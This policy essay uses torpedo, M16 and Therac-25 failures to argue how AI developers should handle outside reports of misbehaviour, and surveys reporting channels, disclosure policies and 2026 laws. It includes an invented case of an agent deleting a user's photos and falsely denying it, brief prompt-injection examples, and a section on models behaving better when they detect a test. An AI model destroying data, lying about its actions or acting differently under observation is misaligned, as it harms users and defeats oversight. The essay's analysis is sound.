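In April 1940, during the invasion of Norway, U-boats made 38 attacks on warships and transports. The 13 larger boats together sank one freighter. Nedelchev's *The Norwegian Operation and the Torpedo Crisis* describes how Günther Prien, the German navy's most celebrated captain, fired eight torpedoes at stationary, overlapping transports and hit nothing. Nedelchev puts torpedo failures at 30 to 35 percent of attacks. The navy's inquiry classed 41.8 percent of attacks as misses explained by long ranges, fast targets and other difficult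 conditions, so the captains' aim was also part of the problem.

By the end of 1939 the high command had replaced both Wehr and the Torpedo Inspector. After the Norway campaign, Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, ordered an inquiry that led to a court-martial. According to the Naval Submarine League article, four senior officers were found guilty. Wright writes instead that in December 1941 the court acquitted the former Inspector and convicted Wehr and two engineers, who each spent about six months in prison. Weapons and Warfare's *HMS Glorious sinking* quotes an officer who called the court-martial "a travesty of justice" because the naval command escaped judgement. The command was partly responsible, since it had refused requests for ships to test the magnetic exploder on at sea. The verdicts came too late to speed up the repairs. U-boats had gone back to contact shots, with an improved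 exploder, in June 1940, and the number of ships they sank had recovered quickly.

A last fault in the depth control survived until the end of January 1942, when Otto Ites, the 23-year-old captain of U-94, made an unscheduled inspection of his torpedoes. The depth control compared the water pressure outside with air sealed in a chamber at normal atmospheric pressure. Inside a submerged U-boat the air pressure rose, because the crew kept releasing compressed air, and some of that air leaked into the chamber. The torpedo then ran deeper, until the water pressure balanced the extra air:

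extra depth = extra air pressure ÷ ρg

A leak that raises the pressure inside a torpedo by a tenth of an atmosphere makes it run about a metre deeper. According to Nedelchev, inspectors then found the same excess pressure in half of the torpedoes on submarines in port. Torpedoes on a test range had not spent weeks inside a submerged submarine, and Dönitz later wrote that trials could hardly ever reproduce the conditions of real operations.

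Dönitz could change his captains' firing orders at once and take complaints straight to Raeder. This shortened the argument over whether the torpedoes were at fault, but it did not show him why they failed. Between 2 October and 8 November 1939, U-boat captains were twice ordered to stop using the magnetic exploder and twice ordered to resume, as one proposed remedy after another failed. Lockwood had less influence over his navy's designers, but he ran trials that gave definite answers. Giving authority to the commander whose crews use a weapon seems to help most when he also orders a decisive trial.

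### The M16 rifle in Vietnam

Soldiers in Vietnam reported that their M16 rifles jammed in combat. Officers and sergeants who complained through the chain of command were told that the M16 was a fine rifle and that the troops were not cleaning it properly. One junior Marine officer wrote to a senator, a congressman and two newspapers that at least 40 of his men had reported malfunctions after a single engagement.

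The Army had changed the ammunition. TIME's *Defense Powder Pains* traces the trouble to 1964, when the Army learned that Du Pont could not mass-produce the original powder to specification. Most of the cartridges then used a different kind, called ball propellant, from Olin Mathieson. Bartocci, writing in the firearms trade press, thinks the choice of powder was defensible but says nobody tested the rifle and the new ammunition together before troops used them in Vietnam. He thinks the main cause was the chamber, the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge, because the Army had not had it plated with chrome. Bare steel rusts in a damp climate, and a spent cartridge case can stick in a rough chamber.

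The Army was partly right about cleaning. TIME accepted that poor maintenance had caused some failures and that critics had exaggerated the jamming, and an unplated chamber needs more care. But a rifle that ordinary soldiers in a jungle cannot keep clean enough to fire has a design fault. The Army could have tested its explanation by firing carefully cleaned rifles with both kinds of powder in a hot, wet place.

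Later trials in Panama came close to that. The rifle malfunctioned about once in 296 rounds there, compared with once in 1,922 rounds in the acceptance tests. The same research showed that separate tests of rifle and ammunition were not enough, because each powder needed a rifle that suited it. By then the Army had fitted a new buffer, which controls how the rifle's moving parts recoil. The modified rifle was less reliable with the original type of powder than with the ball propellant.

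Complaints about the M16 led to action only after they reached people outside the Army. An article on the history site Bunk describes how soldiers wrote to their parents, who sent the letters to their congressmen. By the middle of 1967 the rifle had been in combat for about a year and a half. The Army's M16 Rifle Review Panel records that on 3 May 1967 the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee appointed a special subcommittee, led by Richard Ichord of Missouri. The committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) came out on 19 October. TIME reported that the Defense Department had ordered changes to all the services' M16s, including about 135,000 in Vietnam.

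### The Therac-25 radiation machine

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of radiation. It relied much more on software than earlier machines in the series, which had separate protective circuits. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

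CCNR's *Fatal Dose* reports that the first known victim felt a red-hot sensation during treatment at a hospital in Georgia and immediately told the technician, "You burned me." He replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist could not explain it, but he telephoned AECL to ask about it.

In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped red mark on her hip, and on 31 January the hospital wrote to AECL. The company replied on 24 February that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred, according to Leveson and Turner's *Major event time line*. By then AECL had sent an engineer to investigate an injury in Hamilton, Ontario, and, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, had known since November that the patient in Georgia was suing. There is no evidence that AECL passed the Georgia report on to the people who handled later ones, so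 the employee who answered Yakima may not have known about it. As a result, each hospital believed its case was the only one.

AECL gave the same answer after an overdose in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the machine overdosed a second patient four days later.

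The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then found the cause by experiment. A practised operator could correct a mistyped treatment so quickly that the screen showed the new prescription while parts of the machine were still set for the old one. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until the physicist explained that he had to type fast.

AECL reported the accident to the US Food and Drug Administration, which declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986. In January 1987 a different software fault led to another overdose at Yakima. BTW Media explains that an eight-bit counter could roll over to zero, and that the program then skipped a check on the position of equipment in the beam. An eight-bit counter returns to zero on every 256th step. A tester who tried the check at 100 random moments would have had about a 68 percent chance of never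 seeing the program skip it:

(255/256)^100 ≈ 0.68

In February 1987, under pressure from regulators, AECL advised its customers to stop using the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* reports that this advice stayed in force until August. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so little is known about how AECL developed and checked the software, and the exact cause of the first three overdoses remains unknown.

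### What four scandals cannot show

| Case | First reports | Maker accepts a fault | Correction | Who forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 | December 1941 | Ten-foot depth error after about 7 months | After about 21 months | Lockwood, with help from King |
| German torpedoes | September 1939 | Depth error after 7 weeks | Usable contact shots after 9 months; last depth fault found after 29 | Dönitz and Raeder |
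| M16 | About the start of 1966 | After about a year and a half | Modifications ordered in 1967 | Soldiers' families and Congress |
| Therac-25 | June 1985 | After about 10 months | After about 26 months | Hospital staff and regulators |

The table is weaker evidence that makers resist complaints than it looks, because anyone who looks for scandals will find cases in which the users were right and the maker was slow. If the users are wrong, or the maker corrects the fault in a week, historians have little to write about. Suppose 1,000 products attract serious complaints, the complaints about 900 of them are mistaken, and makers deal promptly with 80 of the other 100. Someone who studies four of the remaining 20 will find that the users were right every time, although they were right only one time in ten overall.

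Users have been wrong too. In the 1980s many American owners of the Audi 5000 reported that the car had accelerated by itself, but government investigators concluded in 1989 that most of these drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. Dönitz was also mistaken in April 1940, when he suspected that Britain had protected its battleships from magnetic torpedoes by demagnetising them. That summer a German scientist fired 80 test shots at six ships, some of them demagnetised, and found that a torpedo at the proper depth would still have exploded under every ship.

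The four cases are not fully independent either, since two of them concern torpedoes of the same period with similar exploders. Those two can be compared with the case of Britain's Royal Navy, which had the same trouble with magnetic exploders but, according to the Naval Submarine League article, quickly abandoned them for contact exploders. Wright notes that British submarines sank 18 merchant ships during the five weeks of the Norwegian campaign. The technology therefore did not make the long German and American delays unavoidable.

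Famous cases can show how a maker comes to dismiss accurate reports for months, but not how often this happens. An AI developer could estimate its own rate by testing a random sample of the reports it had dismissed.

### The argument from these cases to AI

The case for applying this history to AI has four premises:

1. A maker's tests cannot reproduce everything that happens in use.
2. Users therefore meet some failures before the maker does.
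3. Makers have reasons to discount what users report.
4. A cheap trial can usually show who is right.

The historical cases support all four, but a sceptic has a good reply to each because AI models differ from torpedoes, rifles and radiation machines.

### Developers can watch real use

A developer's tests matter less if the developer can observe actual use. The Bureau had only captains' accounts, whereas a developer can often look up the exact words of a conversation, the model version and the settings. This difference weakens the comparison most for failure rates, because a developer can count failures that the Bureau and the submariners could only estimate.

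The German navy kept records that were closer to logs. For every torpedo, captains recorded the type of exploder, the settings, the conditions and the result, and sent the Inspectorate a copy. The Inspectorate could calculate from these reports that 101 of 440 magnetic shots (23 percent) between November 1939 and June 1940 had exploded without hitting anything. This gave it a good estimate of the failure rate, but it still had no exploder that worked.

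Logs also leave things out. If a chatbot confidently gives bad medical advice and the user thanks it, the log will not show the harm, which occurs later and elsewhere. The record can be wrong, as it was at Tyler, where the screen displayed a prescription that did not match the machine's settings. Staff searching millions of conversations will find only the faults they think to look for.

Developers can use a user's report to decide what to search for in their logs, then use the logs to check whether the user described the incident accurately. An outside report is therefore more useful to a developer with good logs than it would have been to the Bureau, so this objection strengthens the case for good reporting.

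### Users have no training, and some are hostile

In prewar training, a new U-boat captain had to complete 132 simulated attacks before firing a real torpedo. Most chatbot users have no training. Some misunderstand what the chatbot can do, some invent failures, and some work hard to provoke them. A developer therefore cannot assume that users who report failures are competent and honest, as Lockwood could assume of his captains.

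Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports and only ten describe a real fault. If it dismissed them all, it would be right 99 percent of the time and would miss every fault. Now suppose it has an automatic replay that confirms 95 percent of the real faults and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the rest. The replay would pass on about 29 reports, roughly a third of them real:

0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 990 ≈ 29

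An expert could read 29 reports in a day, so a high proportion of bad reports is a reason to check them quickly rather than ignore them.

Untrained users can also often describe accurately what happened to them, even though they are poor judges of why it happened. The patient in Georgia knew nothing about the Therac-25's software, but she knew that the machine had burned her. The technician understood the machine far better, and that understanding led him to tell her that a burn was impossible.

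No submarine crew wanted its own torpedo to fail, but some AI users deliberately try to make a model fail. Developers may still need to know about these failures, because they have to protect their models against misuse. This difference does weaken the comparison. With AI, the torpedo case can at most justify testing what users report, not simply believing it.

### Corrections can take hours

The makers in these cases had reasons to discount reports. They were proud of their designs, trusted their own tests and worried about cost or blame, and AECL was also facing a lawsuit. An AI developer can sometimes correct a model by rewriting its standing instructions, which requires no factory, conversion kits or docked ships. If a correction costs so little, the developer has less to lose by admitting a fault. Within days, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

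Cheap, quick repairs remove only one of the reasons for dismissing reports of failure. The first remedy for the Mark 14's depth error was also free, yet the Bureau resisted accepting the true size of the error for months. A company that can repair its model overnight may still worry about its reputation, its legal position or the date of its next release. It may also trust its own evaluations more than the reports.

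When developers can correct faults quickly, disbelief also makes up a larger part of the total delay, so they gain more by judging reports well. If a developer takes 30 days to accept a report and one day to correct the fault, disbelief accounts for 97 percent of the time users are exposed to the fault.

A maker that acts quickly may correct the wrong thing and consider the matter closed. AECL modified the Yakima machine in September 1985 in response to the overdose at Hamilton, and three months later the modified machine injured the patient with the striped mark. Developers cannot correct some faults in AI models quickly. Retraining a model takes longer than changing its instructions, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded to their computers.

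### A model can change before the test, or because of it

The trials at Albany and Kahoolawe settled the argument because a torpedo runs the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A developer that has replaced its model can still test the old version if it kept a copy. A model that detects signs of a test and behaves better than it does in ordinary use is a harder problem.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of conversations of a certain kind, but in only 0.2 percent when something suggests a test. If the replays look like ordinary use, 150 of them have a 95 percent chance of showing the behaviour at least once. If they look like a test, the chance falls to about 26 percent:

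1 − 0.998^150 ≈ 0.26

A clean result would then be much weaker evidence that the model is sound than holes in the net at the right depth would have been for the Mark 14. Reusing the exact words of the original conversation should help, because the model then gets the same text as before. This helps less with an agent, because the copied files and imitation accounts it works with may look artificial.

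If the misbehaviour appears in a replay, the report was right, whether or not the model detected the replay. Failure to reproduce a fault does not rule it out. In 1986, AECL's engineer could not reproduce the software fault at Tyler, although it was real.

Of the four objections, this one weakens the comparison most, because the torpedo story ends with trials whose results even the Bureau accepted. AI developers may have to act on some reports they can neither confirm nor rule out. The objection also makes user reports more important. If a model behaves differently when tested, its usual behaviour can be seen only in real use, so the evidence has to come from the developer's logs and the people using the model at the time.

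## How AI misbehaviour is reported to developers today

A submarine captain reported a bad torpedo mainly through his patrol report. Someone who sees an AI system misbehave can report it in at least seven ways, but none guarantees that anyone will investigate.

Developers need these reports because automatic monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Some of those people may have been the companies' own engineers, but the software had still not flagged the incidents they reported.

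Suppose a photographer asks an AI agent to tidy the folders on her computer. The agent deletes 4,000 pictures, and when she asks where they are, it says it deleted nothing. She still has the log of the commands it ran, which shows the deletion. The example is invented, but all the reporting routes available to her are real.

### Seven places to send one report

The quickest way to report misbehaviour is to use the feedback button beside the agent's answer. It often sends the conversation with the complaint, so staff can check what was said. But a large developer receives far more feedback than its staff can read, so most of it probably ends up as statistics or training data. The user can expect an automatic thank-you and perhaps nothing else.

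She could also use the developer's safety form or write to its safety address. Ordinary users can submit OpenAI's Report Content form, but it is meant for content that breaks OpenAI's policies, and deleted pictures are not content that a model produced. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, which Longpre and colleagues found confusing even for experienced researchers. If she picks the wrong one, her report goes no further unless someone forwards it.

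A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security faults. OpenAI and Anthropic take such reports through Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which host these programmes. Reviewers mainly assess whether an attacker could exploit the fault. Suppose an AI agent deletes a photographer's pictures. If the agent misunderstood her, her report is probably out of scope. If it followed hidden instructions in a document in one of her folders, she has found a prompt injection, an attack that makes a model treat text it is reading as a command. Many programmes would accept that report and some would pay for it, although she loses the same pictures in both cases.

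The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of security vulnerabilities to the affected companies and helps them agree on when to publish. It accepts reports about any company's systems, so it would be useful if one set of hidden instructions worked on several developers' agents. However, it handles vulnerabilities rather than ordinary mistakes, and it cannot order a company to correct anything.

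The AI Incident Database has a broader scope. It covers alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment, which includes the photographer's loss. But it mainly collects events that have appeared in the news, and its editors have no power over the developer, who may never read the entry.

General databases also record little about how an agent failed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database makes details of autonomy and causes optional, while the OECD's monitor has no explicit place for them. The new registry makes them compulsory and marks a detail as missing if the evidence does not support it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on input from 23 experts, concludes that reports of security incidents need to cover an agent's autonomy, its memory, and any tasks it delegated to other agents. In the photographer's case, an investigator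 would want to know what permissions the agent had and whether it ran the delete command itself.

Members of the public can report AI incidents confidentially through a California state portal, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office. But the portal is for "critical safety incidents", a legal category meant for events such as deaths and billion-dollar losses.

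Finally, she could post the log on social media, where she has no form to fill in and no restrictions on what she can report. Engineers read such posts, and public examples helped Anthropic find the faults in Claude Code in 2026. But she is unlikely to get an answer unless the post attracts attention, and the log may reveal private information. If the post describes a way to attack the agent, attackers can also read it before the developer has a fix.

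### What the FLARE-AI study found

To compare these routes, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems between July 2025 and January 2026. Eleven had working forms, and the twelfth was an OECD framework that some governments use internally. The table gives eight of them:

| System | Whose AI it covers | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
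| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, Report Content | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Anyone's | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
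| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Anyone's | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Anonymity matters most to people who see a failure at work and could lose their job or a contract for reporting it. However, the developer cannot ask an anonymous reporter for a missing log.

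Between June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers. Some security researchers tried early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had found. From the comparison and these consultations, the study identified five design problems:

1. Reporters could not find the right channel. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms, and fewer still knew about coordinators such as CERT.
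2. The rules on scope were unclear, and the systems classified harms in different ways. Google, for example, defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three in its reward programme.
3. Forms collected too little of what developers needed, or demanded too much of the reporter. Most recorded a model's name but not its version or the product through which the person had used it.
4. Organisations seldom passed reports on. The researchers found little evidence that developers share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.
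5. Few systems gave guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children. Someone who attached such an image as evidence could commit a crime.

To replay an incident exactly, a tester needs the details missing in the third problem. Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, their own software or other companies' products. If a user reports only that "Claude deleted my files", the developer has to guess which combination of these to test.

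Security researchers warned that too many compulsory questions on a reporting form would discourage people from reporting, while developers wanted enough detail to reproduce the fault. The researchers' own tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to satisfy both by showing only the questions that fit the case.

The tool begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The photographer would answer yes to the first question, probably no to the second, and no to the third. She would then have to fill in six fields, and could fill in up to 30. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.

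She can download the report without FLARE-AI storing it, or send it simultaneously to any she selects from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. This would save her from filling in several forms, but it could also give each recipient more reports to sort. Security researchers warned that near-identical reports might flood the system.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped to develop FLARE-AI, which should make its reports easier for them to use. The tool can send the photographer's report to the right company, but the company can still ignore it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker corrections. Some of its designers work for organisations that handle such reports, including Google and CERT, so the study is not a disinterested test of the tool.

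### Legal protection for outside testers

FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw. This approach draws on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025), which proposed better disclosure of flaws by third parties. Third parties are people who neither work for the developer nor test under contract to it. They far outnumber the people a company could employ, know about subjects its staff do not, and have less reason to protect its product.

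People who deliberately test a model take a legal risk that ordinary users do not. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the photographer's agent regularly deletes files, so she fills a spare computer with copied folders and plants hidden instructions in some of them. This could break terms of use that forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and the developer might close her account or threaten to sue.

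A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Longpre and colleagues consider this protection essential. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found safe-harbour clauses in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, but in only 18 percent of the others.

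A company's promise binds only that company, so it does not protect a tester from a prosecutor or from another business whose data the agent exposes during the test. American copyright rules make limited exceptions for security research.

Companies may also fail to act on what invited testers find. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless the company tracks what its red-teamers find, corrects the faults in order of risk, and checks that the corrections cause no new problems.

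### Why developers exclude so much misbehaviour

More than a third of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied (36 percent) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The companies that make the underlying models did better, with only 8 percent lacking one. But only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, and what those companies accepted depended heavily on the kind of problem:

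| Problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction, or copying a model by studying its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its safeguards | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination, or inventing facts | 1 | 6 |

The agent's false denial to the photographer would probably count as a hallucination, the type of problem companies were least willing to accept reports about. Yet most of the public incidents in the study involved what models said or produced rather than technical attacks. These figures describe policies up to August 2025, and companies were revising them often, so some policies probably cover more types of problem now.

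Eight companies justified these exclusions by saying that the problems had too little demonstrable impact, and seven regarded them as expected behaviour. Five said they could not be reproduced reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly" in the way that a programmer can fix a faulty line of code.

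These are good reasons to limit payments, because a company that paid for every report of an invented fact could keep paying indefinitely without learning anything new. They are weaker reasons for not reading the reports. A fault that is hard to reproduce can still affect many people. The photographer's loss was confined to her own session, but the same agent may be running on thousands of other computers.

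Some developers decide separately whether to read a report and whether to pay for it. Google has a separate programme for abuse risks, and Piao and colleagues counted five companies with a dedicated channel for AI vulnerabilities. Anthropic's policy invited reports of any safety concern about its models. Among companies with published rewards, nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most other faults of similar severity, and four paid less.

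Developers also have reasons to keep reports private. A report may contain a user's personal conversation or a method that attackers could copy. It may reveal trade secrets or help a competitor. In software security, researchers commonly agree to delay publication until the company has a fix ready.

That argument is much weaker when no attacker is involved. If an agent sometimes deletes files by mistake, publishing that fact gives criminals little help and lets other users make backups or restrict the agent's permissions. The Bureau's notice about the Mark 10 torpedo helped crews in the same way. Openness can also speed up corrections. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure by outsiders led software companies to fix flaws much faster.

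### The law in December 2026

California, New York and the European Union have written reporting duties into law, and the EU has added a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Both American laws apply to "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their main provisions are in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) and the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate.

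| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models made or used in New York | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk |
| What counts | Critical safety incidents | The same | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, including major security breaches |
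| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | National market surveillance authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
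| Whistleblower protection | For certain employees | None in the Act itself | Through the EU's general directive | Through the EU's general directive |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In practice, probably December 2027 | Already in use |

A critical safety incident in California can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
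- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

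Only the last of these can require a report before anyone has suffered harm. The photographer's agent deceived her but did not deceive its developer, and her loss was far from catastrophic, so neither American law would require a report.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside companies hired to evaluate models are not protected. Users and independent red-teamers are not protected either, because they are not employees.

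New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought the Act close to California's law but kept the shorter deadline. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped whistleblower protections, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law.

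The federal government may still weaken both laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, the president told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but SB 53's own terms say it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

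In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to any of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Sidhu and colleagues give the Article 73 reporting deadlines as two days for disruption to infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The code of practice adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. The photographer's loss might count as serious harm to property if the pictures were her livelihood. But Article 73 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in employment or education. An agent that tidies folders would not normally be in that class.

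The EU has also postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, so it doesn't include the duty to report incidents, which is in Article 73 in a different chapter. But that duty probably has little practical effect until the new dates, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are postponed.

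The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act that they learned about through their work, so, like California's rules, it does little for an ordinary user who finds a fault at home.

### When the duty to report begins

These duties begin only when a developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that a qualifying incident has happened. Suppose a user reports on 1 March that an agent ignored orders to stop and injured someone. The support team dismisses the report. An engineer reopens it in June and concludes on 10 June that the user was right. SB 53 does not define the word "discovered". If the company is taken to have discovered the incident on 10 June, its 15 days end on 25 June, 116 days after the user's report.

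New York's rule is stricter because its 72-hour period can also begin when the developer learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A detailed report with a complete log might meet that standard on 1 March, whatever the support team decided. A vague complaint would not, and neither Act requires the company to look for the missing facts.

A rule requiring a report within 15 days of discovering a fault would have done little for submarine crews early in 1942. The Bureau did not accept that its torpedoes ran ten feet too deep until that summer, so it would not have had to report the error before then.

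Members of the public can report critical safety incidents directly to the states. But both laws require the responsible office to review reports from developers and only allow it to review those from the public. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. California can share them with legislators and the governor, but may remove what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California must publish its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Outsiders will find it hard to tell from these summaries whether a developer ignored earlier warnings.

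The EU requires more once an incident has been recognised. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that providers must then investigate, although the AI Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find. The code of practice sets further expectations for the companies behind general-purpose models, including more structured reporting. But the duty to investigate applies only to serious incidents, so it would not cover the photographer's complaint or most others.

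Both state laws go some way towards a broader duty. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a way for people to contact it, though it does not have to answer them. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a plan for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. Neither law requires a company to promise in its plan that it will examine every credible outside report of such an incident, but if a company did, breaking that promise could lead to a fine of up to $1 million in California.

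California's rules for employees come closest to requiring developers to answer reports. Large developers must let employees covered by the law report serious dangers anonymously within the company. They must update the employee each month on the investigation and what the company has done, and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter. Developers don't have to do any of this for users who report the same dangers.

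## Rules for escalating reports of AI misbehaviour

As of December 2026, the law leaves developers largely free to decide which outside reports they investigate. A developer can limit that freedom by writing its own rules before a complaint arrives, when nobody knows whose work it will concern. Seven such rules follow from particular failures in the torpedo case.

### State in advance what evidence requires a test

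In early 1942, no rule required the Bureau to order a net trial after a set number of complaints. If the Navy had decided in peacetime that three well-documented misses by different captains required a net trial within two weeks, the Bureau would have had to run one whatever it thought of the captains.

An AI developer could promise to replay any complete conversation that appears to show serious harm, and to test for any behaviour that three unrelated users report in the same week. The rule should set a deadline for each test and name the person who orders it.

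Some of these tests will find nothing, and troublemakers can see from a published threshold how many false reports they need to send. A more serious objection is that nobody can foresee every kind of evidence, so staff may feel entitled to ignore a report that just misses the threshold. The rule should therefore set a minimum and leave staff free to test whatever else worries them.

### Let someone outside the team close the report

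The Bureau's judgement of its own torpedo stood until King intervened. A developer can let the team that built a model investigate a report of misbehaviour and recommend closing it, but require someone outside the team to agree before the report is closed.

People who report software security flaws have a form of appeal. curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and its maintainers decide which of its bugs receive a CVE, a public identification number for a security flaw. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes a reporter who appealed against one refusal in February 2026 to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times, received much the same answer each time, and upheld the refusal on 24 June.

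The appeal took 134 days. The delay did little harm because curl had fixed the bug before the appeal began, but 134 days would be far too long if a fault were still hurting people. Outside judges also know less about the product, so they may defer to the team that built it.

Publishing a refused report is another way to check the refusal. When a company declines to correct a flaw, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in many companies' software, publishes its full report and its own assessment of the company's reasons. Google Project Zero (2019) found that companies then assessed its reports much more carefully. AI developers could publish refused reports only if they contain no private conversations or dangerous methods.

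### Check a test that disagrees with users

When Newport's nets and its depth recorder gave different depths, Newport doubted the nets. If several independent users report a behaviour that a developer's test does not detect, staff should check the test before they dismiss the reports.

Investigators can check whether a test detects a problem by running it on known failures. Suppose several people read 20 conversations and agree that the chatbot flattered the user in all of them. If the automatic grader passes 12, it misses about 60 percent of such cases, and a clean result from it means little.

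The altimeters in US Army helicopters also needed this kind of check. In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the helicopter had been above its permitted altitude. The Army had not made sure that its pilots knew how far their altimeters could err. These altimeters calculate height from air pressure, which the flow of air around the helicopter can distort, much as the flow of water caused errors in the torpedo's depth control. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB recommended that the Army verify its recorded flight data at least every 18 months.

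These checks take engineers away from other work. Engineers might also keep adjusting a sound test until it agreed with mistaken users. To prevent that, they should choose the known failures before seeing how the test scores them. If the test then catches nearly all of them, the developer has better grounds for rejecting the complaints.

### Reopen old reports after every correction

Lockwood and English stopped looking for faults once the Bureau had admitted the depth error. After each correction, an AI developer should rerun the cases from earlier reports, including those it dismissed, and keep open any report whose symptoms remain.

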